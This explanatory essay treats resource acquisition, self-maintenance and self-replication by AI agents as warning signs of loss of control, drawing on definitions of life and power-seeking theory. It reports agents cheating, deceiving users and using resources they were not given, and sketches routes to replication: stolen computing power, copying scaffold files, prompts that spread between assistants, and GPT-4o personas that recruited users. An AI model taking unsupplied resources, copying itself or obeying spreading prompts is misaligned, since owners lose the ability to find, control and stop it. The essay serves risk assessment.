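# Self-Maintenance and Self-Replication as Warning Signs in Autonomous AI Agents

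## AI agents and the definitions of life

An AI agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop. The program carries out commands in the model's text, such as opening a file, loading a page or running a script, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces its next step. Agents of this kind can now do some of what living things do: they obtain resources, copy themselves, keep themselves running and, in small experiments, evolve. Companies and governments treat some of these abilities as warning signs, because an agent that has them could become hard to stop. The wider worry is called loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks that need to be assessed and mitigated.

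### Agents, and evidence about them

The model at the centre of an agent is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send text to the model and receive its replies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can modify such a model in unrestricted ways.

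The rest of the agent is the scaffold, which some authors call a harness. It consists of the looping program, the prompts and the stored memory. Without tools, the weights can only emit text, but if the scaffold connects them to a command line and a payment card, that text can start programs, move files and spend money.

In philosophy, "agent" implies something like having purposes of one's own. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examines whether a language model qualifies. The engineering term covers any model in such a loop, whether or not it meets the philosophical definition.

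Claims about AI agents should be sorted by whether the evidence shows a capability, a propensity or an actual event. A capability is what an agent can do when told to, and a propensity is what it tends to do without instruction. If researchers tell an agent to copy its weights to a second computer and it succeeds in eight runs out of ten, they have measured a capability, but not whether the agent would ever do this unprompted. If they give it an unrelated task and it copies itself anyway in two runs out of a thousand, they have measured a propensity. If a company finds an unexplained copy of its agent on a rented server, that is an actual event, and it shows that at least once the agent had the capability, the opportunity, and either the propensity or a human instruction. News reports often treat capability results as if they were actual events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss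 of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes the evidence on capabilities and propensities as scattered and unevenly evaluated, and adds that many evaluations give performance figures without linking them to loss of control.

A useful warning sign must appear early enough for people to act on it. An agent with copies on ten thousand machines is easy to notice, but by then the sign comes too late. The sign must also be rare in harmless systems. Suppose that 100 of a million agents are slipping out of control and all 100 display the sign. If 1% of the harmless agents also display it, there are about 10,100 alarms, and 99% of them are false. If only one harmless agent in 100,000 displays it, there are about 110 alarms, and about 100 of them are real.

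Scientists who search for life on other planets face the same difficulty. They look for biosignatures, which are chemical traces that non-living processes rarely produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* entry points out that a biosignature is convincing only once researchers have ruled out every non-living source. In the 1970s, one experiment on NASA's Viking landers returned the result that its designers had associated with life, but results from the other instruments conflicted with it, and scientists judged the result inconclusive.

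### Five families of definitions

There is no agreed account of which properties set living things apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there are perhaps thousands of competing definitions, and *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2023) lists 135. A workable grouping comes from Arend Hintze, who works in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems to study them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) sorts the definitions into five families and considers how language models fare under each.

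Thermodynamic definitions of life go back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who proposed in 1944 that an organism maintains its order by consuming free energy, meaning energy that can do work, from its surroundings. Hintze finds language models not so different from organisms here, since they need energy and training turns electricity into the order of a trained model. The comparison is loose, because a weight file keeps its order on a disk with the power off, whereas an organism that stops consuming energy usually falls apart. A running agent does consume energy continuously, but so does a fire, so a definition this broad would not help identify dangerous software.

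Tibor Gánti's chemoton model, first proposed in 1971, is more demanding. It couples a metabolism, a membrane and a template that carries information. Language models have plenty of information but no metabolism or membrane. Hintze considers it unsettled whether a language model can use that information as a template for making another model, and sets out to test this.

The third family rests on autopoiesis, a word that the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana coined from the Greek for "self" and "making". He and Francisco Varela defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components which, by interacting, keep regenerating the network. The components also mark the system off as a distinct unit in space. The standard example is a cell. Its enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, among other things, and the membrane keeps the enzymes concentrated enough to work.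 Maturana and Varela contrasted systems like the cell, which produce themselves, with systems that produce something else, such as a car factory.

Hintze judges that language models come close to autopoiesis. They already write code and training data used to train and run language models, which is a first step towards producing their own components. Each model is also a bounded thing, a file, although it does not build its boundary as a cell does. Whether such a system qualifies depends largely on what counts as part of it. If it includes the developer's engineers, data centres and chip suppliers, it does regenerate itself, but so does a car factory if its suppliers, workers and customers are included. A single agent mostly makes things other than its own components, such as reports, software and bookings. An agent that restarts its own crashed process or repairs its own scaffold is slightly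 closer to a cell, though it still makes none of the hardware it runs on.

The best-known definition describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The astrobiologist Sara Walker, in *Life doesn't have to be biological*, traces it to a NASA working group that John Rummel organised when he managed the agency's exobiology programme. Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, heritable variation, and differences in how many offspring each variant leaves. Hintze drops the word "chemical", as artificial-life researchers have long done, arguing that it builds accidental features of life on Earth into the definition. Whether language models then qualify depends on how they reproduce. A model that spreads by copying its weight file produces exact duplicates, so it replicates without evolving.

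The last family of definitions uses no single criterion. In *The problem of defining life*, Abbott and Persson borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Board games, ball games and solitaire share no one feature that all non-games lack, yet people recognise a game by its overall likeness to others. Life may be a cluster of this sort, in which an entity counts as alive if it has enough of the usual properties. Abbott and Persson tried the idea with a statistical model, which separated living from non-living things by overall similarity. But they had trouble finding one set of criteria that both defined known life and helped to identify unfamiliar kinds. An AI agent is an unfamiliar kind, and Hintze observes that cluster definitions offer no sharp test for it.

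### A description used twice

The Darwinian definition of life requires reproduction. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed an abstract machine that can reproduce without its descendants becoming simpler. This looks paradoxical because a machine that builds others would seem to need more complexity than its products, as a factory is more complicated than a car, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

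The design has a constructor, A, which reads a description φ(X) of any machine X and builds X. It has a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, makes A and B take turns and attaches the fresh description to the fresh machine. Give the combination A+B+C the description φ(A+B+C), and the following happens:

1. A reads φ(A+B+C) and builds a second A+B+C, which at this point has no description.
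2. B copies φ(A+B+C) symbol by symbol.
3. C hands the copy to the new machine, which now has everything it needs to repeat the process.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. If it couldn't copy the description, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. Living cells turned out to work the same way. They translate DNA into proteins and use separate machinery to copy the DNA.

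Von Neumann also wanted his machine to be able to evolve, so he allowed for a further part, D, that does something unrelated to copying. All descendants inherit an error in the machine's description, but not damage to its body. If the description of D changes, the offspring behave differently but can still reproduce. A change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves them unable to reproduce.

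Hintze notes that a language model normally cannot read its own weights, so on its own it cannot copy itself as a program copies a file. An agent with access to the file system can copy its weight file, which then fills both of von Neumann's roles, since a computer loads it to run the new model and the next round of copying duplicates it. File copying is so exact, however, that it introduces no errors for selection to act on. Hintze's experiments with very small models get around this by having a model write out the program that trains its offspring.

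### How the properties come apart

A typical animal feeds, repairs itself, reproduces and belongs to an evolving population, but less typical cases show that one of these traits does not imply the rest. In the table, "worm" means a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help.

| | Takes in resources | Keeps itself going | Makes copies that make copies | Evolves |
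|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | yes, from its host | no | yes, inside a host cell | yes |
| Mule | yes | yes | no | no |
| Flame | yes | while fuel lasts, without repair | yes | no |
| Computer worm | yes, from infected machines | some do | yes | ordinarily no |
| Server that restarts itself | no more than its owner supplies | yes | no | no |

Viruses and mules are the standard hard cases for definitions of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the NASA definition, read strictly, might include viruses and exclude mules, although mules are clearly alive. Biologists disagree about viruses. According to most introductory textbooks, viruses are not living, because they have no metabolism and cannot reproduce outside a host cell. But when Abbott informally polled 40 professional biologists at Lund University, they split almost evenly on whether viruses are alive.

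Abbott and Persson use the example of the mule to distinguish metabolism and self-regulation, which belong to individuals, from evolution, which happens to populations. The same distinction applies to software. An observer watching a single agent may see it acquire something, copy itself or restart itself, but will never see it evolve, because evolution is visible only when generations are compared.

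A flame consumes fuel and spreads, and each new flame can light others. But flames inherit nothing, because how a flame burns depends on its fuel and air, regardless of what lit it. By contrast, Hintze points out that a bus timetable can be a product of selection yet unable to replicate itself. Transport planners improve timetables with genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary candidate solutions and keep the better ones.

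The last two rows of the table matter most for warning signs. A warning sign should be rare in harmless systems, and self-maintenance alone is far from rare, since many servers are meant to restart themselves after a crash. A computer worm is dangerous, but it has a much weaker claim to being alive than a mule does. Counting the lifelike properties of software therefore does not measure how dangerous it is.

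### The dispute over language models

*Are Large Language Models "alive"?*, written by Francesco Maria De Collibus in 2023, soon after a Google engineer declared one of the company's models sentient, makes the most explicit argument that language models are not alive. De Collibus separates life from intelligence. Dust mites are alive but show little intelligence. Organisms were alive long before any of them was intelligent, and they evolved intelligence as a means of staying alive. Nobody has shown that intelligence can lead to life, so fluent conversation is not evidence that a model is alive. De Collibus also argues that a language model is ordinary software, which people can turn off, restart or disable without its being "alive" or "dead" at any point. Finally, he notes that a project to simulate a nematode worm, one of the simplest animals, was still struggling to capture it. He holds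 that until artificial life reaches a complexity comparable to that of biological life, it makes no sense even to ask whether an AI program is alive.

Hintze agrees that life and intelligence are separate but rejects the conclusion drawn from this. The Darwinian definition of life does not require complexity. Viruses and digital organisms (self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a computer) satisfy it, though both are far simpler than a nematode. Whether a language model satisfies it depends on whether the model can produce offspring that themselves reproduce and whether those offspring inherit variation, both of which an experiment can settle.

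Hintze has the stronger argument about complexity, since De Collibus gives no reason why a simple thing could not be alive, and bacteria are fairly simple. The point about switching off is also weaker than it looks, because a dried seed or a frozen embryo nearly stops completely and then resumes. But Hintze's reply works only for readers who already accept a Darwinian definition of life. Someone who thinks life consists in a system continuously producing itself can accept every experimental result and still deny that a file that reproduces is alive.

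That reader may also object that the NASA wording includes "self-sustaining", and no program sustains itself, because each depends on machines and code that it did not make. Hintze answers that no organism passes this test either. Humans must eat the essential amino acids because they cannot make them, and they need a mate to reproduce. Viruses take the entire machinery of replication from their hosts. Even von Neumann's machine relies on the rules of its imaginary grid, so self-replication does not require building oneself from nothing.

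A human needs raw materials, which it uses to build and maintain its own body, whereas a virus needs a host cell's machinery to reproduce. An AI agent's dependence resembles that of a virus, because the agent makes neither its processors nor its power supply. This dependence does not show that the agent is lifeless, since the Lund biologists were evenly divided on whether viruses are alive. Hintze concludes that self-replicating language models meet the Darwinian definition of life "the way viruses and digital organisms do".

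An AI agent's dependence on outside resources also makes it easier to control. It needs electricity, processors and usually an account that somebody pays for, and a person who knows where the agent is running can cut it off from any of these.

A more general disagreement is whether the right organisation is enough to make something alive, whatever it is made of. Defenders of what philosophers call strong artificial life hold that it is. Opponents reply that a representation of a living thing is not a living thing, or that life requires chemistry. No test of an agent will resolve this, because the two sides can agree on everything the agent does and still disagree about whether it is alive.

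### What researchers say when asked

*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025; published in *Biological Theory* in 2026) collected definitions of life, each about three sentences long, from 68 researchers in biology, physics, computer science, engineering and neighbouring fields. Three language models scored how far each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 to 1, and a clustering procedure used the averaged scores to sort the definitions into eight groups. Two overlapping groups contain 45 of the 68 definitions. In one (24 definitions), life is a goal-directed system that processes information to maintain itself; in the other (21), it is a self-organising process that sustains itself by dissipating energy. The two groups centred on self-replication contain 11 definitions in total. Self-replication, the criterion on which Hintze rests the case, is therefore a minority view in this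 sample, and self-maintenance is closer to the mainstream.

These figures support only tentative conclusions. The respondents were hand-picked, two of them co-wrote the study, and Bender and colleagues make no claim that the group is statistically representative. The three models agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54% of pairs, so other models might have grouped the definitions differently. By the same study's count, 54% of the definitions treat life as a matter of degree, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers often understand the distinction between life and non-life as a difference in kind. Even this selected group of specialists divided almost evenly on whether there is a line between the two, so a regulator would be unwise to wait for them to decide whether an AI agent is alive.

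Bender and colleagues also suggest that the language models of the time might fall between definitions of life that stress goal-directed cognition and those that stress self-replicating information. In their view, such models process information and pursue goals but lack material autonomy and self-maintenance. This judgement applies more to models than to agents. A scaffold with permission to restart processes, rent servers and edit its own files supplies some of what they found missing, though it does not make the agent materially independent.

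### Alive and dangerous

Hintze ties the question of life to the question of risk, arguing that whether AI could be a competitor to humans at all depends on whether it is alive. The worm is a counterexample. It competes with the owners of computers for their machines, sometimes very successfully, and hardly anybody thinks that it lives. Nor does being alive make a thing hostile. De Collibus imagines that a future artificial life form would behave rather like an elephant, which sometimes crushes people, by accident or when provoked, but spends most of its time looking for food and water. Whether an agent is alive and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and an answer to either leaves the other open. (Moral status is another question again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most people kill bacteria without a qualm.)

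The definitions are still useful for the question of danger, because they single out properties that people can observe and test one at a time. Four of them bear on whether humans can keep control of an agent:

- Resource acquisition: the agent obtains money, accounts, credentials or computing power beyond what the task's owner supplied.
- Self-replication: the agent produces a running copy that can itself produce further copies.
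- Self-maintenance: the agent keeps itself running by repair, restart, relocation or resistance to interruption.
- Adaptation under selection: a population of agents changes across generations because copies differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants.

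## Acquiring money, accounts and computing power

Resource acquisition, in which an agent obtains more than the task's owner supplied, loosens its dependence on whoever pays for its processors and accounts.

If a company gives an agent $200 of cloud credit to analyse some data and the agent spends $180 on servers, it has used its budget and acquired nothing. If the company tells it to run an online shop and it makes $500 in sales, it has acquired money with permission, and the money belongs to the company. If the credit runs out halfway through the analysis and the agent rents more servers on an employee's account, it has taken something nobody granted it. Only this last case is a warning sign in itself. Earning money still matters because the same skill could support an agent whose owner had lost control of it. Ordinary software can also acquire computing power, as when a website automatically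 rents extra servers because traffic has risen, but there a person has set the rule and the spending limit.

Some agents acquire resources they were not given, but without stealing them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary of work by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model through a particular account. The account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the outputs, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Nobody lost any money, because the service was open to all, but the task's owner had not supplied it.

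### The comparison with metabolism

Resource acquisition by an agent is only partly like metabolism. A running agent needs a steady supply of resources, as an organism does, but it uses computing power to produce text and commands, whereas a cell uses food to grow.

Unlike a cell that has run out of energy and died, an agent that has run out of credit can be restarted years later by anyone with its weights and stored memory. Money also has no close counterpart in a cell. An agent with money can buy servers, data or human labour, whichever it is short of, from sellers who don't need to know what the buyer is. A household budget is a better model than a metabolism for the question of control, which depends on the agent's income, its running costs and who can close its account.

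### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that even a chess-playing robot would try to steal resources unless its designers were very careful. He gave his reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

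Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. More resources would serve the goal better.
3. The agent is capable enough to work this out and act on it.
4. The resources are worth more to the goal than they cost to obtain.
5. Nothing else in the agent's goals or training weighs against the means of getting them.

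Omohundro supports the first premise with a result from economics. An agent that does not behave as if it were maximising a consistent measure of value can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Competition and the agent's own self-improvement should remove such flaws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is less sure about this, since an agent that never meets anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

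Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These intermediate goals include acquiring resources, preserving oneself and improving technology. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults, for example, feel no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because not filing would interfere with their other goals.

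Bostrom argues that the second premise can hold even for a modest goal, and gives the example of an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent is a pure maximiser and nothing else is worth more to it, it keeps checking and acquiring the means to check. A slight disadvantage to further checking would be enough to stop it.

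That makes the fourth premise important, and Bostrom allows that it often fails. Agents may do better to use the resources they have if they can't easily acquire more, lack the technology to turn them into something useful, or face equally powerful rivals. Omohundro also makes an exception for agents whose goals include terms that explicitly oppose acquiring resources, and recommends building such terms in. The argument as stated is therefore conditional, predicting that capable agents will acquire resources when doing so is easy and nothing restrains them.

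### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward function that assigns each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

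The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state, such as "shut down", has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

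The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to reshuffle the same values among the possible outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can turn left and die, or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six ways to assign the values. Dying is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is the best in the other four. Most of these reward functions therefore favour staying alive, because it leads to more outcomes.

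Turner and colleagues prove a general result about an agent that can go left or right. If the environment meets certain conditions, and going right leaves open a relabelled copy of every option that going left does, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of reshuffling any reward function among states make going right optimal as make going left optimal. They also show that policies which maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown when it is modelled as a state with no exit.

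None of the theorems is about money or computing power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The proofs assume perfect policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Even under those assumptions, the state with more power is not always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between a state with power 3/4 and a state with power 2/3, and with random rewards the state with less power is the right choice two times out of three. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

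### Objections and replies

Trained models are rarely optimal at anything, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with the condition that the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that whenever some setting makes it choose the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging that setting makes it choose the larger set. For example, suppose a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and steers Pac-Man into the ghost only on a 1. The rule maximises nothing, but five of its six settings keep him alive. A rule that always steers him into the ghost is not retargetable, so their result does not apply to it.

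This addresses optimality but still relies on counting settings, and the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped. That doesn't show how likely the person was to become a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not raise the odds. Training shapes an agent's values as upbringing shapes a person's, rather than picking them at random.

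Thorstad also objects by applying the theorems to a modified case, in which "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. It offers the most options, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If they would avoid it because they see it is shutdown under another name, then counting states does not predict what they do.

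Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems offer no evidence that training is difficult in this way. The theorems fail as forecasts of what a particular trained agent will do, though they still help explain why an agent needs no malice or survival instinct to resist shutdown.

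Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for its goals. Money would help with most of what Thorstad wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even fewer people would try to take over the world. He adds that language models seem to understand such limits. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This exchange is weak evidence, since a model's answer about what it would do may differ from its behaviour during a hard task.

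The rest of Thorstad's case is against the very strong claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Behavior can be a warning sign when it is much less extreme than that. An agent that takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power without permission should worry its owner, regardless of how likely it is to disempower humanity.

Other philosophers have tested the thesis with decision theory and found partial support for it. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and finds that rational choice still favours preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this gives an agent reason to disempower humans, because humans are themselves a source of options. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents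 pursue power by default?* (2025), concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to say which choice brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Present systems are not in that position, so the economics and their observed behaviour are better guides.

### When copying pays for itself

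Suppose one copy of an agent earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and that setting up another copy costs K. The copy saves r − c a day and can pay for a second after K/(r − c) days. If every copy does the same and reinvests everything, the population grows at a rate of

g = (r − c)/K per day,

and doubles about every 0.69/g days. If r is less than c, there is no growth, and each copy runs only until its savings are gone.

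This example assumes a round figure of $2 an hour, or $48 a day, to rent a machine with one data-centre processor. A large model needs several such processors, which raises c accordingly. K is set at $240, or five days' rent. The earnings in the table are also illustrative.

| Earnings per copy per day | Rented machine (c = $48) | Stolen computing power (c = $0) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | loses $28 a day | doubles in about 8 days |
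| $40 | loses $8 a day | doubles in about 4 days |
| $60 | doubles in about 14 days | doubles in about 3 days |
| $100 | doubles in about 3 days | doubles in about 2 days |

An agent that rents its computing power has to be good enough at business to cover the rent. An agent that steals it can get by on any income, and may need none, because K is then the effort of getting into another machine rather than a price. Computer worms have always spread this way, without earning any money.

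An agent that runs on stolen machines can lose them to their owners. If people shut down a fraction d of the copies each day, the growth rate falls to (r − c)/K − d. With d at 10%, the renting agent that earns $60 a day shrinks by 5% a day instead of growing by 5%. The thief with the same income still grows by 15% a day, and stops growing only if its victims shut down 25% of the copies each day. The formula also overstates the renting agent's growth because it holds r constant. A thousand copies offering the same service would compete with one another, and their earnings would fall towards c.

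An agent needs less money to keep running than to copy itself. If it pays for its own hosting from a wallet, it needs to earn only c, and K applies only when it makes a copy. Even with no income, it can run until the wallet is empty, so $1,000 would keep it on the $48-a-day machine for about three weeks. Whether it can be cut off also depends on its model. An agent built on an open-weight model can rent hardware from anyone, while one that pays a developer for every reply stops when the developer closes its account.

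### What agents have earned

In the first half of 2026, r was low for open-ended business. 80,000 Hours reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

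Both results measure what the agents can do, since they were following instructions to do business. Four days is a short time to start a company, and many human founders would also have earned nothing. But the outcome fits a wider pattern in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or making it faster, but they did much worse at work that calls for strategic judgement. Running a business depends mostly on judgement, and the feedback is slow and noisy. Paid programming work is much closer to what agents do well, so an agent might break even selling small pieces of software well before one could do so managing a shop. The models are changing fast, so neither result sets a lasting upper limit on r.

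Poor business sense is also a limited safeguard. It keeps r low, which stops an agent that must earn the money for its computing power, but has little effect on one that pays nothing for it.

### Why an agent would take extra computing power

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

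Agents' motive for acquiring resources has more to do with completing tasks than with ambition. According to 80,000 Hours, training strongly rewards models for completing tasks, or for appearing to. Agents also tend to work under a limit on computing power, both in tests and in ordinary use. When a task is hard and the limit is tight, extra computing power makes success more likely. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their bounds or deceived users to finish the work or seem to. It counts acquiring or using resources not meant for the agent as one form of overstepping. On a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

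This behaviour is instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents try to get computing power only as a means to unrelated goals. It is also evidence against relying on a model's good answers to hypothetical questions, as Thorstad does with GPT-4o. But the behaviour does not necessarily come from the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Training that rewards successful cheating could produce a habit of taking whatever is available without weighing means and ends, and such a habit might not extend to resources that are useful only in the long run.

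Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. It judged that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. However, it expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

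## What counts as an AI copying itself

If an agent runs on one machine, its owner can stop it by switching that machine off. If the agent has copied itself elsewhere, the owner has to find every copy, because any that is missed can make more. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, note that international statements on AI safety commonly list self-replication as a "red line". But researchers have used "self-replication" for very different acts, from duplicating a file to setting up a working agent on another computer.

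### Four questions about a copy

Four questions settle whether a particular case counts as self-replication, and how much it matters:

1. What does the agent copy? It may copy the weights, the scaffold, or only a prompt and some stored memory.
2. Who supplies the hardware? It may be the agent's owner, a hosting company, or a victim who knows nothing about it.
3. Does the copy run?
4. Can the copy make another copy?

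Pan and colleagues at Fudan University add that the copy must be "separated" from the original, meaning that it keeps working if the original stops.

| Case | What the agent copies | Whose hardware | Does it run? | Can it copy itself again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a weight file | weights | anyone's | no | no |
| Starting a sub-agent | a prompt | the owner's | yes, during the task | only if the scaffold allows it |
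| Installing weights and scaffold on a second machine | the whole agent | anyone's | yes | yes |
| Moving the scaffold while calling a company's model | scaffold and memory | a host's and the model company's | yes | yes, while the company answers |
| Sending a prompt that other agents pass on | a prompt | the recipients' | yes, inside other agents | yes |

A weight file on a disk does nothing until someone loads it. Engineers routinely copy such files for backup or to serve more customers. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside server without permission would alarm its developer, but it would have completed only one step of replication.

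Many scaffolds let a model hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which is a fresh instance of the model with its own prompt. A sub-agent may be able to start others, but it normally uses the same account and stops when the owner ends the main program. Counting sub-agents as replication would trigger the warning for a large share of ordinary agents.

### Copying the agent without the model

An agent can also spread without copying its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes how this could happen with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold that sends its requests to a model run by a company. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They hold the agent's character, instructions and notes. Everything else is free to download. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so even a megabyte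 of text files is a millionth of the size and uploads in about a second.

In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a hosting company where she has an account. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its own files across and starts the program. Two agents with the same character and aims are now running. This becomes a problem if Alice stops paying attention, or if the second agent makes a third that she doesn't know about. Some hosts offer free servers, so the first few copies might cost nothing, but the essay predicts that such agents would eventually need to raise money for their running costs.

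Copying only the scaffold counts as self-replication on the four questions, but the copy depends on a model running elsewhere, whereas a copied weight file does not. Pan and colleagues left out models available only through a company's servers, reasoning that the company could stop both the agent and its copy by turning the model off. That is a good reason to treat scaffold-only copying as less serious, but not to ignore it, because an agent can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model on a rented machine. A hosting company can close the server if it can find it, and payment companies can block a card more easily than a cryptocurrency token. According to the essay, shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. Its example of a very difficult case is a hypothetical agent that uses an open-weight model and a hosting network with no central operator. One project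 had advertised such a network for agents, but according to the essay, the project was probably a cryptocurrency scam.

The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which caused large financial losses and damaged trust without threatening civilisation. It also predicts that scaffold-only copying will appear sooner than copying of weights, because it is much easier for the agent. This is informed argument rather than a test result. It seems right about the technical steps, which are routine for current agents, but it is less clear whether such agents could earn enough to keep running for long.

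### Prompts and personas that spread

Even less has to be copied when only text spreads. For example, an email could contain a hidden instruction telling any AI assistant that reads it to add the same instruction to the emails it writes. The text replicates using the model, scaffold and hardware of each assistant that obeys it, much as a virus uses host cells, but no agent has copied itself. The text can still do damage because every infected agent receives the same instructions, but its victims can get rid of it by deleting it or teaching their agents to ignore it.

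A persona (a character that a model plays) can spread in a similar way with human help. *persona self replication experiment*, published in April 2026, describes how "awakened" personas of OpenAI's GPT-4o spread in 2025 by persuading users to run particular prompts. OpenAI trained its models against them, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat interface. It could do this because it controlled the weights and the hardware.

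The experiment tested whether such a persona could move to other weights if it had better tools. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o to hold the persona firmly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed the persona about what a successor should preserve, and the two models wrote 50 conversations to match its answers. After training on these, an ordinary GPT-4o rated the awakened identity well above six alternatives, even without a prompt describing it. On a scale where zero means no preference, the identity's score rose from −1.08 to +1.38. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

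The researchers also asked the original persona to pick out its own answers from pairs. When the other answers came from the GPT-4o successor, it was right 29 times out of 50, which is no better than chance. But when they came from a GPT-4o that had been given the persona's prompt without the training, it mistook that model's answers for its own 39 times out of 50. The test therefore cannot show that training produced a more faithful copy than the prompt alone would have. People also designed the procedure and supplied the training access, so the experiment shows that a persona can help specify its own successor, but not that it can spread without human help.

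### The tests of 2023 and 2024

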